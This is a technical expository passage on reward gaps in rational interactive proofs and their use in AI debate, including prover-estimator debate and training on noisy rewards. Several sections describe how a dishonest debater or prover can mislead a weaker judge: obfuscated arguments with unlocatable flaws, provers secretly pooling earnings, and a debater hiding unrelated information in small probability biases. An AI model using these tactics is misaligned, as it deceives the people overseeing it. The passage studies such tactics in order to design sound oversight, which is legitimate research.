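Chang (1999), in *Bounded Queries, Approximations and the Boolean Hierarchy*, describes the Boolean hierarchy, a sequence of classes that makes the comparison possible. A problem at level k has k numbered NP questions for each input, and the answer is yes if the highest-numbered question with a certificate is odd-numbered. Level 1 is NP. Level 2 includes the problem of deciding whether the largest clique has exactly 100 people. Question 1 is whether there is a clique of at least 100, and question 2 is whether there is one of at least 101.

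The stepwise payment rule applies directly to these problems. When the check is nearly perfect, the reward gap at level k is about 1/(k + 1), so it is about 1/2 for NP, 1/3 for the exact-100 question and 1/11 for level 10.

The levels are all different unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Chang shows that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that finding a largest clique does not reduce to finding one at least half as large. If the levels are different, then for any constant gap, some problems have a protocol with a smaller constant gap but none with the original gap, and no single constant gap works for every problem that has a protocol with a polynomial gap.

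A verifier can get a larger gap by asking for a less precise answer. In the clique example, accepting an estimate within a factor of two reduces the number of questions from 1,023 to ten. Chang cites earlier work with Gasarch and Lund that found a tight trade-off, in which a closer estimate of the largest clique's size generally requires more questions.

Comparing gaps that shrink as the input grows takes some care, because Chang points out that one can lengthen an input with meaningless zeros without changing the number of questions. Padding an n-bit input to m = n² bits turns a gap of 1/n into 1/√m, although the prover risks the same amount of money. Padding does not change a constant gap.

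### When a payment can serve as a verdict

Chen and colleagues convert some rational proofs into ordinary interactive proofs in three steps.

First, the verifier turns each payment into the 0-or-1 lottery described earlier, using 1 + ⌈log₂ γ⌉ extra coin flips, where the brackets mean rounding up. For γ = 60 that is seven flips, with 128 equally likely outcomes. For a payment of 0.7, the verifier rounds 0.7 × 128 = 89.6 up to 90 and pays 1 with probability 90/128, or about 0.703. Rounding raises any average payment by at most 1/(2γ), so at least half of the gap remains, here 1/120, and the gap parameter γ at most doubles. (The lemma as printed halves it, but the proof and the later steps are consistent with doubling.) The lottery barely changes the averages, but it makes each payment noisier, which matters when the prover is a model in training.

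Second, the verifier ignores the prover's stated answer and treats a payment of 1 as acceptance. This works only if, among inputs of a given length, the lowest honest payment on a "yes" input exceeds the highest honest payment on a "no" input by a noticeable amount. The NP protocol meets this condition because an honest prover earns 1 on every satisfiable formula and 1/2 on every unsatisfiable one.

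Third, the verifier repeats the protocol to reduce the errors. With the NP protocol it can accept only if all runs pay 1. Satisfiable formulas always pass, and an unsatisfiable one passes twenty runs with a probability of about one in a million. (If the verifier also rejected every "no", a bad proof would pass one run with probability at most 1/3 instead of 1/2.)

In less favourable cases, the verifier counts how often the lottery pays. Suppose it pays with probability at least 0.6 on "yes" inputs and below 0.5 on "no" inputs. A verifier that accepts when more than 55% of runs pay needs about 1,400 runs to keep both error probabilities below one in a thousand. The general formula of Chen and colleagues gives about 110,000 runs for inputs of length 1,000. Under either calculation, a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many runs.

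A large reward gap alone does not provide such a threshold. In the exact-100 problem, the stepwise rule pays 1/3 if the largest clique has fewer than 100 people, 2/3 if it has exactly 100, and 1 if it has more. The gap is about 1/3, but the honest payment for "yes" lies between the two honest payments for "no".

Using the stated answer does not help either. If there is a clique of 101 people, a prover can leave one person out, claim that 100 is the maximum, and earn 2/3, the same reward an honest prover earns when 100 is the maximum. Nothing in the message shows the verifier that a larger clique exists. The verifier can rely on the answer only because the prover could have earned 1 by revealing the larger clique.

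The counting protocol fails the condition as well. Suppose the verifier must decide whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. An honest prover earns 1 − p(1 − p), where p is the true fraction, and this payment is the same at 1/2 + δ and 1/2 − δ. For example, it is 0.76 at p = 0.6, where the answer is "yes", and also at p = 0.4, where the answer is "no". At p = 0.5 the answer is "yes", but the payment is 0.75, which is less than at p = 0.4.

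A verifier could again try to accept only claims of "yes". But when p = 0.4, a dishonest prover can report that exactly half of the assignments satisfy the formula and earn 0.75 on average. An honest prover earns the same average when exactly half of them do, so repetition can't distinguish the two cases. Asking whether strictly more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula breaks the tie, but leaves a margin of only 2 × 4⁻ⁿ for n variables. For a formula with ten variables, which has only 1,024 assignments, bringing both errors below one in a thousand would take about four trillion runs.

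## Several provers and the size of the gap

With one prover, the verifier got a constant gap for NP problems by reading the whole certificate. Some certificates are too long to read, such as a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries. If the verifier asks a single prover about a few entries, the prover can make up values that fit together. A second prover that hears only one of the questions cannot adjust its answer to fit the other questions, because the provers cannot communicate once the protocol starts, though they may agree on a plan in advance.

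### Checking one gate with two provers

Chen and colleagues show how this works for a circuit whose wiring the verifier can look up. Call the provers P₁ and P₂.

1. P₁ announces the circuit's output.
2. The verifier picks a random gate and asks P₁ for its type, its two inputs and all three values.
3. The verifier picks one of these three values at random and asks P₂ for it.
4. The verifier pays 1 if P₁'s reply fits the circuit, the input and the announced output, and P₂ gives the same value as P₁. Otherwise it pays nothing.

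Honest provers always earn 1. Without P₂, a dishonest P₁ would also earn 1, because it could invent three matching values for whichever gate the verifier picked. But P₂ answers one question without knowing which gate P₁ is describing, so its possible answers form a fixed table with one value per gate. If the announced output is wrong, this table must contain a mistake at some gate. The verifier picks that gate with probability 1/g, where g is the number of gates. P₁ must then either report the mistake or change one of the three values, and the verifier asks P₂ for the changed value with probability at least 1/3. The reward gap is therefore at least 1/(3g).

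For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the gap is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the two sides exchange about 130 bits. In Azar's one-message protocol, a single prover sends all of the roughly one million gate values, and the gap is 1/g. Adding a second prover cuts communication by a factor of about 8,000, but it also cuts the guaranteed gap by a factor of three. The two-prover protocol also works for exponentially large circuits, which have too many gate values for a polynomial-time verifier to read, but the gap is then exponentially small.

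### What cooperating provers can settle at each gap

NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates checkable in exponential time. Ordinary interactive proofs with several provers handle exactly these problems. Chen and colleagues reuse the payment rule for NP. The verifier pays 1/2 for "no". For "yes", it runs an ordinary two-prover proof and pays 1 if the verifier accepts. The provers lose 1/2 for a false "no" and at least 1/6 for a false "yes", so the gap is constant even though the verifier reads only a tiny part of the certificate.

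The provers in this model cooperate, meaning that they maximise their total payment and split it in proportions fixed in advance. As with one prover and NP questions, the gap determines how many parallel questions the verifier can settle. The full version of the paper gives three exact classes:

- With a constant gap, the class is P^||NEXP[O(1)]: a polynomial-time algorithm asks a fixed number of NEXP questions, all at once.
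- With a noticeable gap, it is P^||NEXP: the algorithm may ask polynomially many such questions, again all at once.
- With an exponentially small gap, it is EXP^||NP: an exponential-time algorithm asks NP questions all at once, and both their number and their length may be exponential.

Even the constant-gap class contains every NEXP problem and its complement, which is the same problem with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped. Ordinary multi-prover proofs cannot handle all of these complements unless NEXP equals the class of these complements, which most complexity theorists doubt.

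In the protocol for EXP^||NP, the verifier checks random gates of an exponentially large circuit that prepares NEXP questions and evaluates the replies. A correct "yes" earns more than a correct "no", so the provers might corrupt the circuit to turn a "no" question into a "yes" question. Chen and colleagues set the payments so that this corruption gains at most one unit when the verifier picks the question, while a faulty gate loses two units when the verifier picks that gate. Each question has its own gates and the verifier picks all gates with equal probability, so the corruption never raises the provers' expected payment.

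Two provers and three rounds are enough for all three classes. The provers answer, the verifier asks, and the provers reply. For constant and noticeable gaps, one can translate any protocol into parallel questions and build a two-prover protocol from them, which keeps the gap constant or noticeable. In the general simulation for exponentially small gaps, P₁ writes out an entire conversation, while the verifier sends P₂ a random guess at the earlier messages and asks how the conversation continues. Payments and fines apply only if the guess matches. If the earlier messages contain 100 bits, the guess matches with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so even a protocol with a constant gap ends up with an exponentially small one.

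A more efficient protocol for NEXP replaces the ordinary two-prover proof with Brier's rule. The provers choose a table as their certificate and report what fraction of the verifier's possible checks it passes. An honest report earns most when the true fraction is 0 or 1, so the rule also rewards choosing a table whose fraction is near 0 or 1. To keep the provers from choosing a table that fails every check, the verifier first runs a separate check and pays nothing if the table fails it. The verifier's work and the communication grow only in proportion to the formula's length. But if the best table fails a small fraction δ of the checks, a false "yes" loses only about δ²/11 of the budget. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a protocol this efficient can have a noticeable gap.

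A similar contrast appears in quantum computing. *Sumcheck-based delegation of quantum computing to rational server* (2019) gives one-round protocols in which a client with an ordinary computer pays a quantum server for its answers. The gap is exponentially small with one server, but constant with two servers that share entangled particles and cannot communicate.

### Shorter messages for a smaller gap

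Chen and colleagues (2018) use a second prover to reduce the communication in almost any rational proof. Suppose the original protocol exchanges C bits and the verifier reads only a few of them.

1. P₁ announces the answer.
2. The verifier flips the coins for the original protocol and sends them to P₁, which returns only the bits that the original verifier would read.
3. The verifier picks one of the C bit positions at random and asks P₂ for that bit. It tells P₂ only what the original prover would have known when sending it.
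4. If the two provers disagree about the bit, they pay a fine of 1. If they agree, the verifier works out the original payment R and pays R/(2C).

P₁ knows the coins and could tailor its bits to them, but P₂ doesn't, so P₂'s answers to all possible questions define a complete strategy for the original protocol. The verifier has at least a 1/C chance of picking any given bit that it reads. If P₁ departs from P₂'s strategy in even one of these bits, the average fine is therefore at least 1/C, twice the largest possible reward of 1/(2C). The provers do best to agree, and they then receive the original payment, scaled down.

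Take a protocol with C = 1,000 and a gap of 0.1, in which one prover sends a single message and the verifier flips 20 coins and reads 20 bits. The converted protocol needs one bit for the answer, 20 for the coins, 20 for P₁'s reply, ten for the position and one for P₂'s reply. That is 52 bits instead of 1,000. The loss from a lie falls from 0.1 to 0.1/2,000, or 0.00005. (Payments now range from −1 to 0.0005, so putting them on the 0-to-1 scale barely changes this.)

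In money, the original protocol has a budget of ten cents and puts one cent at risk. The converted protocol can keep both amounts, but the fine for a mismatch must then be $200. Honest provers never pay the fine, but they must be able to, as with the deposit in the spot-check example.

The printed procedure also pays nothing if the original verifier would not have read the chosen bit. With 20 of 1,000 bits read, consistent provers would get paid only once in fifty runs, and the gap would shrink to 0.000001. This rule can even make a lie earn more than the truth if the number of bits read depends on the answer. Suppose the verifier reads one bit after an honest "no" worth 1/2, but 20 bits after a false "yes" that earns 1/3 on average. The false answer gets paid 20 times as often and earns about 13 times as much. Also paying R/(2C) for unread bits avoids both problems, and the gap shrinks by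 the intended factor of 2C.

When C is polynomial in the input length, the conversion keeps a noticeable gap noticeable. A logarithmic-time verifier can therefore decide every problem in P^||NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with parallel NP queries, using two provers and only O(log n) bits of communication. With a single prover, this requires a polynomial-length message. One prover with O(log n) bits and a constant number of rounds suffices only for problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve. If the provers exchange only a constant number of bits with the verifier, a second prover adds no power, because a threshold circuit can again try every joint strategy.

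### Provers that keep their own earnings

Cooperating provers share their money, so the verifier cannot reward one for exposing another. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, assume that each prover maximises its own payment. Their introductory example is the problem of deciding whether the nodes of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. The first prover, P₁, says "no" or sends a colouring. The second, P₂, either approves the colouring or names a link whose ends match.

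| What happens | P₁ earns | P₂ earns |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ says "no" | $1 | not asked |
| P₂ approves the colouring | $2 | $1 |
| P₂ names a link, and its ends match | $0 | $2 |
| P₂ names a link, but its ends differ | $2 | $0 |

The verifier looks up at most two colours. P₂ earns an extra dollar by exposing a bad colouring and loses a dollar by objecting to a good one. P₁ can expect P₂ to act accordingly, so it earns $2 for a valid colouring, $1 for "no" and nothing for a bad colouring. Either prover therefore loses a dollar by making a wrong move.

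The same payments would fail if the provers cooperated. When the network has no valid colouring, the provers earn $1 in total if they are honest, but $3 if P₁ sends a bad colouring and P₂ approves it.

Defining the gap is harder with several provers because a lie may benefit the prover that tells it. Each prover's prescribed strategy must be a best reply to the others' at every point where that prover might have to act, whatever it believes about earlier moves. This includes points that honest play never reaches. If several combinations of strategies meet this condition, the definition works backwards from the end of the game and keeps those that are best for every prover involved.

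A protocol then has gap parameter γ if every combination of strategies that ends in a wrong answer reaches a self-contained part of the game where some deviating prover loses more than 1/γ. This loss is how much more the prover would earn on average if everyone followed the prescribed strategies in that part and changed nothing elsewhere.

When P₂ approves a bad colouring, for example, P₁ earns $2 instead of the honest $1. The definition counts the dollar that P₂ gives up by not exposing the bad colouring. The guarantee therefore protects the verifier only if P₂ cares about that dollar and P₁ expects P₂ to care.

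### Questions that depend on earlier answers

With a constant gap, non-cooperative provers can decide P^NEXP[O(1)], the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a constant number of NEXP queries, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Cooperative provers can decide the same class, because a constant number of parallel queries can replace a constant number of serial ones.

With a polynomial gap parameter, the class is P^NEXP, which allows polynomially many serial questions. It contains the cooperative class P^||NEXP, though Chen and colleagues do not prove that it is strictly larger. The usual way of replacing serial questions with parallel ones could require exponentially many questions here.

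With an exponential gap parameter, the class is EXP^poly-NEXP, in which an exponential-time algorithm makes serial queries of polynomial length to an NEXP oracle. The two models coincide again because such an algorithm has time to make every possible query of that length in advance.

In the protocol for P^NEXP, one prover chooses the questions and two others are paid for answering them. P₁ announces the final answer and the replies to all the serial questions. If these are inconsistent, P₁ pays a fine. Otherwise the verifier picks one of the questions at random and asks P₂ and P₃. Each earns 1/2 for answering "no". For answering "yes", each earns 1 if a two-prover proof succeeds and −1 if it fails. P₁ earns 1 if its reply to that question matches theirs and 0 otherwise.

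With k questions, a lie by P₁ loses it at least 1/k when the others are honest. If P₂ and P₃ give a wrong answer to one question, each loses at least 1/(2k). (Chen and colleagues give 5/6 in place of 1/2, which is correct for a false "yes" but not for a false "no".)

A binary search finds the exact size of the largest clique among 1,024 people in ten questions, so the smallest loss is 1/20. Each of the three payments can vary by 2, for a combined range of 6, so with a total budget of $1.20 the smallest loss is one cent. The single-prover protocol needed 1,023 parallel questions and a budget of $61.38.

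The saving disappears if the provers secretly pool their earnings. Suppose the largest clique has 513 people. The verifier first asks whether there is a clique of at least 513, and the honest replies are one "yes" followed by nine "no"s. If P₁ falsely answers "no" to the first question, the verifier moves on to smaller cliques, the next nine true answers are all "yes", and the verifier concludes that the largest clique has 512 people. P₁ loses 0.1 on average, but P₂ and P₃ together gain 0.9 by answering truthfully, so the lie earns the group an extra 0.8.

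## The honest side's margin in prover–estimator debate

The three-colouring protocol rewards one prover for exposing another's mistake. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a similar way to supervise AI systems, called debate. Two models argue about the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which of them to reward. A judge who can't answer the question may still be able to settle the narrow point on which the debate ends. A debate about a large piece of code, for instance, may end on which version of a library the code uses. Since the models learn from these rewards, a debate protocol helps only if the right answer earns more than a wrong one against a competent opponent.

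### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol with a large margin. One debater writes out every step of the argument for its answer. The other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the judge always answers the same question the same way, the debater with the right answer wins with certainty, so the reward gap is 1 for arguments of any length.

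People's judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the debater state, at each step, the probability that a human would say yes. If the opponent objects to one of these probabilities, the judge collects many human answers to that question and compares the share of yes answers with the stated probability. The right side then wins with probability at least 3/5 and the wrong side with probability at most 2/5, a gap of at least 1/5. Taking the majority of about 130 debates raises the right side's chance of winning to 99%.

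The number of human answers does not depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be large. It grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small shifts in human judgement. Even for K = 1, the printed procedure takes about 20 million answers to the disputed question. (The constants in a machine-checked version of the proof differ, and the paper recommends trusting those.)

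The judge also has to tolerate small errors, up to 1/600 in the stated probability when K = 1. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can use this tolerance to slip the judge information unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while biases this small leave the verdict unchanged. A reward gap doesn't prevent this because it penalises only wrong answers. Holland and colleagues propose checking for biases that persist over several rounds, which limits how much information the debater can pass but takes the judge more work.

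The main drawback of the 2023 protocol is that the debater has to write everything out. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a model may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-checkable version is too long to produce. The debaters would then have to split the claim into subclaims, pick one, and repeat until they reach something a person can judge.

### Flaws that nobody can find

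A dishonest debater can exploit splitting. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could locate the error. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this claim into "no prime factor below X" and "no prime factor above X". One of these must be false, but an opponent that could reliably tell which one at every split could factor the number.

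The method also works outside mathematics. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about equally likely to be true or false if its answer is wrong. It assumes the subclaim, uses it as support, and repeats. Eventually it has assumed enough falsehoods to defend almost anything, without knowing which of its assumptions are false.

A judge cannot reject every long argument in which the opponent claims an error but cannot locate it, because honest arguments can look the same. An honest argument may also depend on hundreds of correct steps, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them is wrong. In either case, nearly every step the judge checks is correct. If a false argument has one flaw among N steps and the opponent can only guess where it is, the opponent finds it with probability 1/N, and the margin for honesty is no larger.

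### How prover–estimator debate works

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The opponent, now called the estimator, only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover earns money by showing that one of these probabilities is wrong, and in which direction.

Suppose the question is whether most of twelve studies support a drug. Eight do, and the judge can decide whether any single study does. The payments depend on a number ρ, which limits how sensitive the main answer may be to errors about the subclaims. Here ρ = 4, as explained below. Let d be the number of successive splits, which is one in this example. The protocol runs as follows.

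1. The prover claims "yes" or "no", and the estimator states the probability P that the answer is yes. The verifier draws a random yes or no with that probability and pays the prover 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, here 1/16, if the draw matches its claim.
2. The prover says whether P is too low, about right or too high, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution for the answers to all the subclaims. The verifier draws one set of answers from it and works out the main answer they imply, v = 1 for yes or v = 0 for no. The prover receives (v − P)/ρᵈ, here (v − P)/4, if it said "too low", minus that amount if it said "too high", and nothing if it said "about right".
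4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the probability that the estimator's distribution gives it becomes the new P. The prover again says whether P is too low, about right or too high. If the judge can settle the subclaim, the verifier pays by the same rule but in full, with the judge's ruling as v. If not, the two sides split the subclaim as in steps 2 and 3, with payments ρ times as large as before.

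The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The table gives the prover's average payoffs in the drug example and, under the same payment rule, for a chain of 100 steps that all have to be true.

| Prover's argument | What the estimator does | Opening payment | Consistency payment | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, 8 of 12 studies | Tells the truth | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
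| True, 8 of 12 studies | Says "no", and that two of the eight, chosen at random, are wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True, chain of 100 steps | Says "no", and that one random step is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| False, chain of 100 steps with one flaw that nobody can locate | Says "no", and that one random step is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, neither the estimator nor the prover knows where the flaw is. If the prover picks a step and says that the estimate of 0.99 is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so its average gain is zero.

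### What honesty is sure to earn

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. In the drug example, the majority disappears only if at least two of the eight supporting studies fail. If each fails with probability ε, the expected number of failures is 8ε, so two or more fail with probability at most 4ε, which gives ρ = 4.

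The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest ones. Suppose that, except on a fraction γ of questions, the prover knows the right answers to all its subclaims, and that, except on another fraction γ, its arguments are ρ-stable. Then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions an honest prover earns on average at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has.

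To see why, let e_d be the estimator's error about the main claim, and let e_k be its error about the subclaim that still has k splits below it. An honest prover always picks the subclaim with the largest error and names the right direction. It receives

- (1 − e_d)/ρᵈ⁺¹ from the opening payment,
- at least (e_k − ρe_{k−1})/ρᵏ from each consistency payment, by stability,
- e₀ from the judge's ruling.

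When the payments are added up, the errors at all the lower levels cancel, leaving a total of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ + e_d × (1/ρᵈ − 1/ρᵈ⁺¹). An estimator that misstates the main probability therefore only increases the prover's total payment.

For dishonest provers, let μ be the fraction of questions that the prover answers wrongly. For any prover strategy and any η > 0, some estimator of limited size holds the prover's average payoff to at most

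(1 − μ)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

A prover that is always wrong thus earns at most η. If we ignore the exceptional questions, an honest prover earns at least μ/ρᵈ⁺¹ − η more than one that is wrong with frequency μ. The bound for encrypted coins had the same form, μ × Δ − ε, but a slightly longer key made ε much smaller, whereas halving η quadruples the size of the estimator.

With four levels of twelve-way votes, the argument has 20,736 claims at the bottom. An honest prover earns at least 1/1,024, and a prover that is always wrong earns at most η. Payoffs in this game range from about −1.33 to +1.33, so on a 0-to-1 scale the gap between these bounds is about 0.00037 before subtracting η. If the best and worst outcomes differ by about $27, that gap is worth about one cent.

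The limit on the estimator's size is much less practical. It is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per split and n is the length of the question.

The exponential factor, 2 to the power 3q, is about 69 billion for q = 12. With η at half the honest payoff, the four-level example allows the estimator more than 10¹⁹ × n steps, and each step may consult a copy of the prover. A real estimator might need far fewer. But the proof builds its estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which nobody has. It therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one.

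### When every step has to hold

In the table's chain, which is not stable, the estimator denies a true claim outright, yet it is off by only 0.01 on each step. No prover can earn more than 0.01 against it, whereas a stable argument guarantees 0.0625. With three levels of 100 steps each, the honest payoff falls to 1/1,000,000, compared with a guarantee of 1/256 for a 4-stable argument of that depth.

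A chain of 100 necessary steps is ρ-stable only for ρ of at least 100, because the estimator can lower its probability for each step by an equal small amount. Setting ρ = 100 makes the theorem apply again, but the guaranteed payoff for the three-level chain is then 1/100⁴, or 10⁻⁸. Checking one of that chain's million steps at random would catch a single flaw with probability 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times as large.

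The chain also shows why the definition must use each subclaim's overall probability. Under the estimator's distribution, each step is 99% likely to be true, but the last step is certainly false if the first 99 are true. The original 2025 paper defined stability using conditional probabilities like this one, which made its main theorem wrong. Three people who later became co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

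Stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports every judgement, because a majority vote then outweighs individual errors. But the judge has to know that the evidence is independent, and cannot establish this just by asking for more judgements. For example, twelve studies that rely on the same faulty data set are worth little more than one.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the original version on the AI Alignment Forum, where Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She had always thought the difficulty was recognising honest arguments, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. In her view, the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020, and it excludes proofs in which every step must be correct. Under the corrected definition,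 such proofs are still admissible, but their margin is too small to be useful.

For stable arguments, a single prover with random checks can do at least as well as the debate. Suppose the prover must name eight of the twelve subclaims as true at every split, and the verifier follows one of those eight at random. If the main claim is false, at most six subclaims are true, so at least two of the eight are false and the verifier picks a false one with probability at least 1/4. After four levels, it catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/256, which is four times the payoff guaranteed in the debate, with no η to subtract. This is the path protocol with votes in place of two-input gates, and it extends to any ρ-stable argument if the verifier weights its choice suitably.

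That agrees with Barnes and Christiano, who concluded that we can trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. The estimator does spare the verifier from working out how sensitive each split is, a task that is easy for a vote but hard for an argument in ordinary language. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also pursues single-prover protocols for computations that rely on outside judgements.

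Another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. In the false chain, such a prover would pick one of the 99 sound steps and earn 0.01, the same as an honest prover earns there. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two models with the same knowledge and similar power, and that a stronger prover could make arguments its opponent cannot answer.

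### Nearly optimal play

Training never produces perfect players, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse approximate equilibria. They model the debate as a Stackelberg game, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it. Suppose neither side could gain as much as ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ by changing its strategy, the conditions on knowledge and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, and the estimator is large enough to make η equal to ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. The prover then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly.

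For 90% accuracy in the four-level example, ε is 0.02. Both players must then be within 0.00002 of their best possible payoff, even though one ruling by the judge can change the payoff by almost 1. The prover's knowledge and the stability of its arguments may each fail on at most one question in 50,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always learns from debates against an estimator that is close to a best response. They suggest taking the estimator's probabilities from repeated samples or directly from a language model's output probabilities. They also propose using the prover's average payoff to check whether training has worked, since a prover that is often wrong should score below a known threshold. This check is reliable only if the estimator is strong, because a prover can also score well against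 a weak one.

By their account, a gap of about 1/n gives a useful training signal after about n debates, which is how long a rare exposure takes to turn up. Random search through an argument with nᶜ steps needs about nᶜ debates. If payoffs also fluctuate for other reasons, the number of debates needed to tell two average payoffs apart grows with the inverse square of the margin, as with the tests in the counting protocols. For a margin of 1/1,024, that means roughly a million debates instead of a thousand.

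## A two-answer model of training on noisy rewards

A rational prover knows the payment rule and can work out the average payment for every possible answer, but a model in training doesn't have those averages. It produces an answer and receives a payment that depends partly on chance, and the training algorithm then makes that answer slightly more or less likely. Whether the model becomes honest depends on how large the reward gap is relative to the randomness in the payments. A model with only two possible answers is enough to work out this relationship.

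### The average update and its noise

Suppose a model gives the true answer to a question with probability π and a false answer otherwise. Such a distribution over answers is a policy. The policy has a score for each answer, and the odds of the true answer are e raised to the difference between the two scores. A policy gradient method samples an answer, observes the payment R, and changes the true answer's score by

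- η(1 − π)(R − b) if the model gave the true answer,
- −ηπ(R − b) if it gave the false one.

The false answer's score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the step size. The baseline b is a reference payment, often the recent average, and an answer becomes more likely only if its payment exceeds b.

The first case occurs with probability π and the second with probability 1 − π, so the baseline cancels out on average. What remains is the difference between the two average payments, and the average update is

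η × π(1 − π)Δ.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for any number of answers. The average update to an answer's score is η times the answer's probability times its average reward minus the policy's average reward, η · probability · (answer's average reward − policy's average reward). With two answers, the true answer's average reward exceeds the policy's by (1 − π)Δ, which leads to the same result.

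Individual updates scatter widely around this average. Let s be the typical distance between a payment and the baseline (the square root of the average squared distance). Leaving out the factor η, the average squared update is then about

π(1 − π)²s² + (1 − π)π²s² = π(1 − π)s²,

so the noise in a single update is about s√(π(1 − π)). Over N samples, the signal adds up in proportion to N and the noise only in proportion to √N. The signal reaches two standard errors after about

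N = 4s² / (Δ²π(1 − π))

samples. If both answers earned the same on average, chance alone would favour the true answer this strongly about once in 44 attempts.

When the verifier pays 0 or 1, each about half the time, s is 1/2. With π = 1/2, the formula becomes 4/Δ².

| Reward gap | Samples if the model is honest half the time | Samples if it is honest 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 10,000 |
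| 0.01 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 0.0001 | 400 million | 10 billion |
| 4⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |

The last row uses the gap of the counting protocol for twenty variables. At a trillion samples per second, drawing the smaller of the row's two sample counts would take about 150,000 years.

The right-hand column is about 25 times the left-hand one because a model that rarely gives the true answer rarely receives a payment for it. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, observed the resulting delay in simulations with ten possible answers. When the best answer started with a probability of 2% or 3%, its probability stayed low for a long time before rising. Using the average reward as a baseline lengthened the delay. The model gave an inferior answer most of the time, so the baseline was close to that answer's reward, and the best answer's probability rose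 only slightly each time the model gave it.

### No method needs much less evidence

A better training algorithm cannot avoid the inverse square. Suppose the true answer wins a payment of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ/2 and the false one with probability 1/2 − Δ/2. A win for one answer is exactly as informative as a loss for the other, so each sample amounts to one toss of a slightly biased coin. To identify the true answer, the algorithm has to determine the direction of the bias.

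This is the majority question from the counting protocols, with δ = Δ/2. There, k tests separated the two cases by at most 2δ√k, so here N samples separate them by at most Δ√N, and any method picks the right answer with probability at most (1 + Δ√N)/2. To be right 95% of the time, a method needs at least 0.81/Δ² samples, which is 81 for a gap of 0.1, 8,100 for 0.01 and about 10²⁴ for 4⁻²⁰.

### Why a larger budget does not help

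A larger budget gives a rational prover more reason to be honest. In training, raising the budget from $1 to $100 multiplies both the gap and the noise by 100. The sample count depends only on the ratio Δ/s, so it stays the same. The updates become 100 times as large, which is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 100. Many training methods divide rewards by their standard deviation, in which case the two budgets produce identical updates.

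The exchange fails only because of noise. An algorithm given the exact average payments could follow the average update directly. At a learning rate of 2/5, the rate in Mei and colleagues' 2020 analysis, it would take about 17/Δ steps to raise the probability of the true answer from 50% to 90%. For a gap of 0.01, that is about 1,700 steps, and multiplying all payments by 100 would reduce the number to about 17.

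A small gap is also harmless if the payments are steady. Suppose the true answer always earns 0.50 and the false one always earns 0.49, with a baseline of 0.495 and π = 1/2. After a true answer, the update is η × 0.5 × 0.005. After a false answer, both factors change sign and the update is the same, so every sample moves the model towards honesty by the same amount. If the verifier turns these payments into Chen and colleagues' 0-or-1 lottery, a rational prover would be indifferent between the two rules, but the training signal would take 40,000 samples to reach two standard errors.

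### Honest answers that never fail

In the path protocol for circuits, noise in the rewards cannot push the model towards lying if the baseline is set to 1, the full payment. An honest prover always receives the full payment, so a true answer causes no update. A false answer causes an update only if the verifier catches it, which happens with probability Δ, and that update makes the true answer more likely.

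The average squared update, again without η, is now (1 − π)π²Δ, and the signal reaches two standard errors after

4 / ((1 − π)Δ)

samples, by which time the verifier has caught about four lies. At π = 1/2 and Δ = 0.01 this takes 800 samples instead of 40,000. For a circuit of depth 20, where the gap may be as small as 2⁻¹⁹, it takes about four million, while a lottery with the same gap and payments near 1/2 would take about a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimate of n debates for a gap of 1/n assumes this kind of noise.

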